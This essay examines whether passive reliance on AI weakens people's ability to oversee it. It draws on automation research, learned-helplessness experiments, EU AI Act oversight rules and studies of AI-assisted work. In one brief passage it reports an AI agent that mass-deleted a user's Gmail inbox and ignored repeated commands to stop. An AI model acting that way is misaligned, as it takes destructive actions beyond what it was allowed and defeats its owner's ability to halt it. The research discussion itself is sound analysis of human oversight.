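# Learned helplessness, active learning and the decline of human oversight of AI

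## The claim, and what overseeing AI involves

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's output or actions and have the power to correct, reject or stop them. The overseer may be a professional reviewer or an ordinary user reading a chatbot's answer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and consider it effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything fails that standard, even if the procedure seems well designed. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

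In software, a programmer who wrote code for ten years may now approve code written by an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many-step tasks with little direction. The volume alone changes the job. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study of practitioners by Lyu and colleagues, in which one participant reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It is hard to read that much code as carefully as a few hundred lines, so people look for shortcuts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar agent-written code and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

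### The claim

The claim is that programmers who use AI passively become worse at checking its work. Passive use means taking an AI's output as finished without producing, testing or reworking any of it. This supposedly lowers programmers' knowledge of the code, or their confidence that they could handle it themselves, and either loss makes them check worse. The claim also has a hopeful part, that building things again or checking them by hand restores what was lost. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, hold a strong version of the pessimistic part, that oversight degrades the overseer.

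Psychology and education supply a possible mechanism for each half of the claim. Learned helplessness is a failure to act or learn after experiences in which one's actions made no difference to the outcome. It might explain why a programmer stops trying. Active learning is teaching in which learners solve, build or explain things rather than only listen or watch. It might explain a recovery if it raises competence and, with it, self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task).

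The phrase "knowledge or confidence" covers two separate losses, and a person can suffer one without the other. Cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to reduce the thinking a task requires, could leave a programmer ignorant of the code but still confident about approving it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which one regular AI user found the work faster but added that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This user seems to have traded skill for speed rather than given up. A programmer who has given up and one who feels sure will both approve the same bad code, but helplessness explains only why the first does so.

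### Bainbridge's argument

The worry about lost practice is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

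Taking over requires skills that operators used to practise in the ordinary running of the plant. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may take over as a beginner, when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also argued that working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback, and that people mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but an operator answering an alarm doesn't have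 that time.

Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a nearly eventless display for no more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer on the grounds that it decides better than the operator, yet wants the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. At most, the operator can judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

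Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. People now distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it because a machine did the work during training. The ten-year programmer risks deskilling, while a graduate who has only ever approved an agent's code risks never-skilling and would have no earlier skill to restore.

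Bainbridge also briefly discusses operators' confidence. Skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that knowledge, they have a boring job that carries great responsibility but gives them no opportunity to acquire the qualities the responsibility demands. However, Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which hardly suggests that those operators had given up.

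The paper suggests two practical remedies: letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is not feasible, paying for simulator practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

Only some of this applies to programmers. Bainbridge argued from scattered studies and plant experience and did not test the whole account. A plant also keeps changing while its operator thinks, whereas code can be read at any pace, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The points about reflexes and oscillating processes therefore apply poorly to programming, but those about unused knowledge and about judging a machine installed for its better judgement apply well. Twenty thousand lines of code a week also brings back much of the time pressure.

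*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models the point about successful systems mathematically. An organisation reviews software changes with an automated checker and decides how much human practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill reduces errors while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, the best checker raises detection in normal operation from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organisation then keeps no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in the organisation with the weakest checker. These figures follow from chosen parameters and don't measure any real organisation. The model is interesting here because nobody in it is helpless or careless. The managers foresee the loss of skill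 and accept it because practice costs money.

### Looking, spotting and acting

An error gets past an overseer in one of three ways. The overseer does not look, or looks and does not see it, or sees it and lets it go. Hence an identity:

chance the error is stopped = chance of looking × chance of spotting it on looking × chance of acting once it is spotted

Multiplying the chances doesn't require the three to be independent, because each chance is conditional on the one before. It does assume that nobody stops an error by accident, for instance by rejecting the work for an unrelated reason. The numbers below are invented.

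| Overseer | Looks | Spots | Acts | Error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and skilled | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Skilled, seldom looks | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Looks, seldom spots | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

An employer who counts only the errors that slip through cannot tell a skilled overseer who rarely looks from a diligent one who spots few errors, yet the two need different remedies. If the employer makes everyone open every item, the skilled overseer stops 76 percent of errors, while the diligent one improves only from 30 percent to 33. Training could bring the diligent overseer back to 68 percent, but even perfect spotting would raise the skilled one only to 38 percent if they still rarely looked.

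Most of the proposed explanations concern one particular factor. Automation complacency, which is monitoring a system too little because it usually works, makes people look less. Deskilling and never-skilling make them worse at spotting problems. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong, so it can occur after a person has looked, and sometimes after they have half-noticed the problem. Learned helplessness, if it occurs here, should show up mainly as not looking and not acting. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish between a reviewer who defers to the machine, an expert who has lost track of the current situation, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. In practice the factors affect one another, because people who never look get no practice at spotting problems, and they have little reason to look if they never spot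 any.

Radiology researchers have long made a similar division. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes how Kundel and colleagues tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30 percent of the misses, the eyes never landed on the nodule. In about 25 percent they landed briefly and moved on, and in the remaining 45 percent the clinician looked long or repeatedly but still did not report it. Some clinicians in this last group presumably judged the nodule harmless, which is a failure to spot the problem rather than a failure to act on it. Still, the results show that knowing somebody looked tells us little about whether they recognized a problem.

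Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment whose results fit the identity almost directly. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error, a mistake researchers plant to see whether the reviewer catches it, but still passed the compulsory checks. The instructions said that those checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

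Of 71 usable attempts at the tasks with hidden errors, 65 included some checking beyond the compulsory step. Participants recognised the error in 30 and fixed it in 26. That gives rates of 0.92 for looking, 0.46 for spotting and 0.87 for acting, or about 0.37 overall. Participants fixed two more errors by other routes. They rarely failed to look, at least in a laboratory where smart glasses recorded their gaze. However, the first two rates depend on what counts as looking. In 23 attempts the checking stayed generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. If only checks aimed at the task's requirements count, looking falls to 0.56 and spotting rises to 0.75, while the overall rate stays the same.

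Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did extra checking in about 92 percent of attempts both before and after, so the gain came from choosing better checks and interpreting the findings better.

Two further results do not fit the simple version of the claim well. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the error survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so low confidence cannot explain most of these failures. People with more experience of AI agents also did no worse at fixing the errors than people with less. Programming skill did matter. Self-rated beginners fixed 17 percent of the errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and a single session cannot show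 whether months of passive use would have reduced anyone's skill.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, a provider (the company that supplies the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. To spot problems, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to act, by disregarding or reversing the output and by halting the system. Article 14 does less to ensure that overseers look in the first place. It requires that they be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness may be a weak remedy. Gan and Gan cite a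 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union said it postponed the date partly because technical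 standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

The wording of Article 14 did not change, but a related duty in Article 4 became weaker. Article 4 used to oblige companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but, as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

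## What learned helplessness is and when it occurs

Article 14 requires providers to make sure that overseers can act, but learned helplessness could stop overseers from trying. The concept comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. Those experiments support a much narrower meaning than the one common today, which covers almost any kind of passivity.

### Three groups of dogs

Overmier and Seligman had found that dogs often failed to escape electric shocks if they had received inescapable ones the day before. The cause might have been the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them. To find out which, Seligman and Maier divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight (*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, 1967).

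The dogs in the escape group lay strapped in a harness and received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. They could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and they became quicker at it. The yoked dogs lay in the same harness, but pressing the panel did not end their shocks. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average shock at the same point in the series, so they received as much shock as the escape dogs. They typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The untreated dogs did not go through this stage.

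A day later, each dog went into a shuttle box, a chamber with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. On each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later. Over ten trials, the escape dogs failed to escape an average of 2.63 times and the untreated dogs 2.25 times, but the yoked dogs failed 7.25 times. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials. When Seligman and Maier tested those six again a week later, five failed on every trial.

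The yoked dogs allowed Seligman and Maier to separate the effect of having no control from the effect of being hurt. Pain, exhaustion or growing used to shocks could each make a dog passive, but the escape dogs had received the same shocks and still jumped about as readily as the untreated dogs. The two shocked groups differed only in whether they could control the shocks.

In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed work on about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. About two thirds became helpless, while the rest escaped normally. About 5 percent of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained some of this variation.

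Critics suggested that the yoked dogs had learned to keep still, perhaps because struggling hurt. Maier tested this in 1970 by training dogs to hold still to end shocks. These dogs were slow to learn to jump the barrier, but they all eventually learned, whereas half of the yoked dogs never did in 12 days of testing. A habit of keeping still therefore slowed the dogs' learning but did not make them helpless.

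### What it means to have no control

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. This can be put as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

The first term is the chance of the outcome if the person or animal acts, and the second is the chance if they don't. If the difference is zero, the act doesn't affect the chance of the outcome. An outcome is uncontrollable if the difference is zero for every available act. A negative difference still counts as control, because not acting makes the outcome more likely.

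Maier and Seligman give the example of an animal that gets food 50 percent of the time when it responds and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. The contingency is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the animal has some control. If food came 50 percent of the time either way, the contingency would be zero, even though responding would be followed by food just as often. We therefore can't judge control from the success rate alone.

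Suppose a software release works 95 percent of the time whether or not a programmer reads the code first. The contingency between reading the code and the release working is then zero, even though most releases work. If reading raises the success rate to 98 percent, the contingency is 0.03. That improvement may be well worth having, but a programmer would need hundreds of releases to notice it from experience.

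In Maier and Seligman's theory, helplessness comes from what a person believes about their control, which can differ from the control they have. An animal experiences a contingency between its actions and what happens to it, forms an expectation about that contingency, and behaves accordingly. Maier and Seligman cite experiments by Glass and Singer in which students worked while loud noise played. Some had a button that they believed would stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them not to press it. None did, yet they performed as well as students who could turn the noise off.

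The expectation that acting is useless was supposed to reduce the motive to try and make success harder to learn from. About a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shocks sat through the first few trials in the shuttle box, jumped and escaped, then went back to taking the shocks. Dogs that had not received inescapable shocks usually learned to escape after one success. Maier and Seligman added an emotional effect, since animals without control often showed more signs of stress, such as stomach ulcers in rats.

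### Students, noise and puzzles

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) tried a milder version on 96 students, with a loud tone instead of shocks. Some students could stop the tone by pressing a button. Others had a button that did nothing, although the experimenter had told them there was something they could do. A comparison group skipped this stage. All three groups then had to stop the tone by sliding a knob. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13 percent for those whose button had worked and 11 percent for the comparison group.

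However, Hiroto did not yoke the groups. Students without control heard five seconds of noise per trial, while those with control heard 1.4 seconds on average. Hiroto pointed out that both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which is some reassurance, but equal exposure would have been better.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, corrected this and asked whether helplessness would carry over from one kind of task to another. Some students heard inescapable noise. Others saw cards with pairs of patterns and had to work out which feature, such as a square border, made a pattern "correct". For some of them, the problem had no answer, because the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. Each student then tried either to stop a noise with the sliding knob or to solve 20 anagrams.

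Students who had faced insoluble problems were worse at stopping the noise, and students who had faced inescapable noise were worse at the anagrams. Insoluble problems had no significant effect on anagram performance until Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with four problems instead of three. Each group had eight students, so these results are suggestive rather than precise. Hiroto and Seligman also acknowledged that the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, so nobody knew whether the effect would occur outside the laboratory.

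The comparison students in the noise experiments heard the same noise as the helpless students and had no more control over it. The only difference was that the experimenters had asked them to sit and listen, not to try to stop it. They later did better than the helpless students on most measures. The uncontrollable noise seems to have done little harm to people who had not tried to stop it, so a contingency of zero is not enough by itself to cause helplessness. Similarly, a programmer who has never tried to check an AI agent's code has had no chance to learn that checking is useless.

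### Why it spreads in some people

The original theory did not explain why one person gives up on a single task while another gives up on nearly everything. In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) proposed that the difference depends on how people explain their lack of control. They can see the cause as internal or external (themselves or their circumstances), stable or unstable (lasting or temporary), and global or specific (affecting many things or few).

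They give the example of a student who does badly on a maths exam and has a verbal exam an hour later. If the student blames a lack of intelligence, they expect to fail both the verbal exam and the maths resit a few months later. If they blame a lack of mathematical ability, they expect to fail only the resit. If they blame exhaustion, they may expect to fail the verbal exam but not the resit, and if they blame bad luck with that particular maths paper, they need not expect to fail either. Global explanations therefore make helplessness broader, and stable ones make it last longer. Internal explanations also lower self-esteem.

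Abramson and colleagues also distinguished personal from universal helplessness. A student who fails after endless study may decide that others could pass but they can't. The father of a child with an incurable disease believes that nobody could save the child. Both may give up, but only the student has reason to think less of themselves. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Bandura, who made a similar distinction. He concluded that people with low self-efficacy, who doubt their own ability, need to develop competence, while people who trust their ability but expect no response from their environment need a different environment. A training course would therefore do little for a reviewer whose managers ignore every objection.

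The evidence partly supports this account. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports an experiment in which depressed people who had failed at insoluble problems did much better on later anagrams if they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. Abramson and colleagues held that both personal and universal helplessness impair performance, but this result could suggest that only personal helplessness does. A possible answer is that "these problems were hard" is also more specific than "I am incompetent", so it gives people less reason to expect trouble with anagrams.

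### The 2016 revision

In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the mechanism backwards: passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant stimulation, and what animals learn is that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that such stimulation strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. This produces passivity without the animal having to learn that its actions are useless. If the animal does have control, circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect this and dampen the brainstem response.

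The 1967 experiment fits both theories. The yoked dogs may have learned that acting was useless, or the escape dogs may have learned that it was useful and been protected by this. Comparing them with the untreated dogs doesn't show which theory is right, because the untreated dogs had not been through the long series of shocks. Maier and Seligman needed evidence from the brain to choose between the two.

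Maier and Seligman also spent much of their 1976 review rejecting a similar rival theory. Weiss and colleagues had argued that severe stress without control depletes norepinephrine, a chemical the brain needs to produce movement. Rats that swam for a few minutes in near-freezing water were afterwards slow to learn to escape shocks, but rats that swam in warm water were not. Maier and Seligman's revised theory involves a different chemical and still gives control a central role, but they now accept a large part of what Weiss and colleagues said, that stress can make an animal passive without teaching it anything.

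The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) welcomes the attempt to test a psychological theory against neuroscience but questions whether the evidence is sufficient. The brain findings also come from animals under severe stress. A person can conclude that effort is pointless after calm thought or because someone told them so, and the brainstem account doesn't rule this out. It seems better to treat this as a separate route to passivity than to assume that the dog experiments explain it.

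### Prevention and cure

In a second experiment in 1967, Seligman and Maier tested whether learning to escape shocks could prevent later helplessness. Nine dogs first spent a day learning to escape shocks in the shuttle box. The next day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, and on the third day they returned to the shuttle box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had never received inescapable shocks, while dogs without the first day's training showed the usual helplessness. This protective effect of earlier control is known as immunisation. The trained dogs had also pressed the panels in the harness more often, although pressing them did not stop the shocks. Seligman and Maier later tested nine more dogs whose first-day shocks in the shuttle box were inescapable, and these dogs gained no protection.

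The trained dogs had already practised the jump required in the final test, so they may have succeeded just because they had learned it well. The 1976 review describes an experiment by Maier and Rhoades that addressed this possibility in rats. The rats first learned to stop shocks by turning a small wheel with their paws, then received inescapable shocks in a tube, and finally had to run back and forth in a shuttle box. The wheel training partly protected them from the effects of the inescapable shocks, even though turning a wheel is poor practice for running.

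Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, treated dogs that were already helpless by removing the barrier and dragging them across the box on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. Three dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 crossings before they began to move on their own. The experimenters then put the barrier back, and the dogs continued to escape.

Both results still hold under the 2016 revision, but their explanation changes. Maier and Seligman originally thought that earlier control made it harder to learn that shocks were uncontrollable, and that dragging a dog across the box overturned its belief that nothing worked. Under the revised theory, experience of control changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks. Dragging the dog across teaches it for the first time that it has control, so there may be no false belief to overturn.

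Removing the uncontrollable event may therefore not be enough, because the animal still has to discover that its actions work. A lack of experience with control is also a risk. Seligman and Groves had already found that dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little control over anything, became lastingly helpless after two sessions of inescapable shock. The experiment that produced lasting helplessness in other dogs used four sessions. The original theory could also explain this finding, so it doesn't show which theory is right. Under either theory, the practical advice is to let people learn that their actions make a difference, preferably before they face a situation they can't control.

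### Rewards that come regardless

A programmer whose AI agent usually produces working code is more like an animal that gets food whatever it does than like a dog receiving shocks. If passivity depended only on whether an animal's actions affect what happens to it, the fed animal should become passive too, a possibility Seligman and Maier raised in 1967.

In 1972, Engberg and colleagues reported what they called "learned laziness" in pigeons. Some pigeons learned to press a treadle for food, others received food regardless of what they did, and a comparison group had little training of either kind. The researchers then lit a key briefly before each delivery of food. Pigeons usually start to peck the key in this situation, even though they don't need to peck to get the food. The treadle-trained birds started soonest, followed by the comparison group and then the birds that had received free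 food.

*Pitfalls Of Organismic Concepts* (Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz, 1973) disputed this. According to Maier and Seligman's account, Gamzu and colleagues argued that pigeons peck the key mainly because the light comes before food, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal, so the test did not measure whether the birds had learned that their actions mattered. They also thought that the free-food birds had probably formed a habit of standing by the food hopper, which kept them away from the key. The treadle-trained birds may also have had a competing habit, but Engberg and colleagues had removed the treadle before the test.

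Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974) ran a similar experiment in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking* and found that earlier training made little difference to how pigeons learned to peck, but did affect how much they pecked once they had learned. Pigeons that had been given free food pecked less than untrained birds. Pigeons trained to press a treadle for food also pecked less, but only if the treadle was still there. Laziness would not explain why the treadle's presence mattered, so Schwartz and colleagues concluded that the birds were busy with competing habits.

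Welker answered the critics with a better test, which Maier and Seligman also describe. Some pigeons first pecked a key for food while others got it free, and then all of them had to press a treadle to be fed. The key stayed in place, so the birds that had worked for their food had to overcome the habit of pecking it. The free-food birds still learned more slowly, and the difference grew when each meal required three presses. Abramson and colleagues later cited Welker's *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons* (1976), along with several studies of people, as evidence that unearned rewards cause deficits, though they also cited one study with contrary results.

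Free rewards may therefore slow the learning of a new way to earn them, but slower learning is not the same as giving up. Abramson and colleagues did not expect unearned success to make people sad, and they cite a finding by Alloy and Abramson that people have more trouble noticing their lack of control when they are winning than when they are losing. The insoluble puzzles involved no shocks or noise, but the students found them frustrating, so they don't show that pleasant events cause helplessness either. The 2016 theory weakens the comparison further, because its mechanism starts with prolonged unpleasant stimulation, which free food doesn't provide. If people do become passive because an AI system keeps succeeding without them, "learned laziness" would be a better name for it than "learned helplessness", though there is less evidence for learned laziness.

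### What a true case requires

To show that someone's passivity is learned helplessness, one would need evidence that:

1. They went through a repeated or prolonged experience that they found unpleasant and wanted to change. The studies of unearned rewards are too disputed to justify dropping this condition.
2. Nothing they could do changed the outcome, so the contingency was zero for every act open to them.
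3. They tried to change it, or at least had reason to try, and found no way to do so.
4. They later fail to act, or fail to learn from success, in a situation where acting would work. If acting still wouldn't work, giving up may simply be good judgement.
5. People who go through the same experience with control do not become as passive.
6. A lack of skill, a competing habit or a sensible decision not to bother does not explain the passivity equally well.

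## Whether using AI makes people give up

Learned helplessness could arise in AI work when an overseer's objections change nothing, when good results come without any effort from the overseer, or when a person gets used to an AI and then has to work without it. The outcome is plainly uncontrollable only in the first situation, but most of the experiments concern the other two.

### When objections change nothing

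Victor Yocco, who studies how people use business software, describes such cases in UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026). A user corrects a price that the AI suggested, and the AI makes the same suggestion next time. A user reports an error and never hears back. A user wants the AI to apply different criteria, but the product has no setting for that. After a few such experiences, according to Yocco, people stop correcting the AI and reporting errors, and he hears remarks such as "There is no point in trying to change it." Their override rate, the share of recommendations they reject or change, drops to nearly zero even though the AI has not become more accurate.

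These users seem to have had repeated, frustrating experiences and to have tried to change them, as true helplessness requires. However, Yocco relies on interviews and observation, gives no override rates and has no comparison group. Override rates could also fall because users are satisfied, are short of time or have a manager who dislikes delays. Yocco suggests that satisfied users, unlike helpless ones, adjust settings and give feedback, but many satisfied people never change their software settings.

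It also matters which outcome the user can't control. If the AI ignores corrections, the user can't influence its next suggestion but can still correct the price it got wrong. Someone who stops trying to teach the AI but keeps fixing its mistakes has understood the situation correctly. They would be helpless if they also let wrong prices through, or if they didn't try to correct a different AI that did respond to corrections. Yocco also describes experienced users who had given up on changing the AI but still kept private spreadsheets and checked its output against their own notes.

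Sometimes an overseer can't affect even the present outcome. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and carried on through repeated commands to stop. Those commands gave the owner no control, but one fright is very different from 64 shocks and might make a person more watchful. In other cases the overseer loses some control but not all of it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist after an AI has ranked the options and filtered the evidence. The recruiter has less influence than it appears, but can still reject the list.

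In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 participants review 90 images from a simulated system for finding faces, which was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Nobody's feedback changed the system, but the researchers told some people that it would update itself from their feedback between rounds, and told the rest that the feedback was for quality control.

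Believing that the system was updating did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was or how much they trusted it. Those told that it would update gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. On the whole, then, they did not notice that they had no influence. According to Maier and Seligman's original theory, they would have had to notice this to become helpless. People also thought that the face finder got worse over the three rounds, and in a similar experiment they thought that a text classifier got better, although neither system's accuracy changed.

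The face experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and Honeycutt and colleagues did not report whether people put less effort into their corrections over that time. They also excluded four participants who had misjudged too many images. That is a sensible way to keep careless answers out of a study of trust, but it could also remove anyone who had given up.

### When good results take no effort

A capable AI may produce a good draft whether or not the person using it contributes much. The person's effort then makes little difference, as in learned helplessness, but the result is welcome, so the situation is closer to the disputed "learned laziness" reported in pigeons.

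Using AI may still make people less interested in the work they do afterwards without it. Wu and colleagues (2025) published four experiments in *Scientific Reports* in which about 3,500 people did office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it. Fortune (2025) reported that their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. However, Dataconomy (2025) reported that people felt more in control once they worked without ChatGPT.

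These people regained their sense of control in the next task but lost interest. Helplessness would not produce this result, because a helpless person should still feel little control. It seems more likely that writing an email by hand is dull just after watching a machine do it in seconds.

The closest later study, by Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026), measured self-efficacy, though it is not an exact replication. About 270 professionals did a writing task typical of their job. One group worked by hand, another developed its own ideas with an AI, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone then did a second task by hand. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* gives the main results. Compared with people who wrote by hand, those who copied scored nearly 10 percent lower on self-efficacy and on how meaningful the work felt,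 and nearly 20 percent lower on their sense that the text was their own. Their self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower after the second task. People who collaborated with the AI scored about the same as those who wrote by hand.

This is good evidence that passive use can lower confidence, at least during a session of 20 to 30 minutes. It is weaker evidence of helplessness, because the people who copied were following the researchers' instructions and had not tried to change something and failed. Neither had the students in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments who only listened to the noise. Yin suggests a simpler explanation, that people lost confidence because they saw the AI do their job well and felt that nobody needed them. While copying, their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result were up to 29 percent higher than in the group that wrote by hand, but their satisfaction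 fell to 21 percent below that group's when they had to write for themselves.

Knowing that an AI has done something can reduce people's effort. In *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rated three slogans for a campaign to encourage drinking more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, labeled as the work of either an AI or a human professional, and could then suggest their own. Those who saw the AI label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest one, a reduction of about 13 percent. Both groups had the same control over the outcome, so a loss of control can't explain the difference. But the effect came mainly from the Dutch participants. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder on a later reading task.

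### When the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured giving up more directly, by letting people skip problems. Its three randomised experiments had 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had access to each problem and would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone as a test. The second experiment repeated this with 11 problems before the test and some improvements to the design. The third used reading comprehension, with five problems before the test and three in it.

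The table gives the results for the three test problems. In each cell, the first figure is for people who had used GPT-5 and the second is for the control group. The first row follows the project page of Liu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Share solved | Share skipped | Solved, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| Fractions, 667 people | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
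| Reading, 201 people | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.90 |

The differences in solving and skipping are statistically significant, except for the skipping difference in the second experiment. Skipped problems also count as unsolved, so the last column estimates the share of attempted problems that were solved. It is a rough calculation from the group averages, dividing the share solved by the share not skipped. Even if the GPT-5 users had solved all of their extra skipped problems, the gap in solving would have closed by only about half in each experiment. The rest comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong. The extra skipping is also modest in absolute terms, at one more skipped problem for every four people in the first experiment, every eleven in the second and every five in the third.

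The first experiment had no pretest and has a problem with attrition, the loss of participants along the way. Someone who is bad at fractions might quit after struggling alone with a few, but would finish with GPT-5's help. The control group would then contain fewer weak participants by the time of the test and would do better even if the AI had no effect on anyone. Also, only the GPT-5 users had help taken away just before the test, which may have annoyed them.

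Before the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems to identify and exclude people who lacked the basic skill. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, which they removed before the test. The gap in solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. Among the people who had solved all three easy problems, about 140 in each group, the GPT-5 users still solved a smaller share of the test problems (0.78 against 0.85), but the two groups skipped at similar rates (0.07 and 0.05). The evidence that people give up, as opposed to making more mistakes, therefore comes mainly from the flawed first experiment and the reading experiment. The reading result remained when Liu and colleagues dropped the two weakest GPT-5 users to make the groups the same size.

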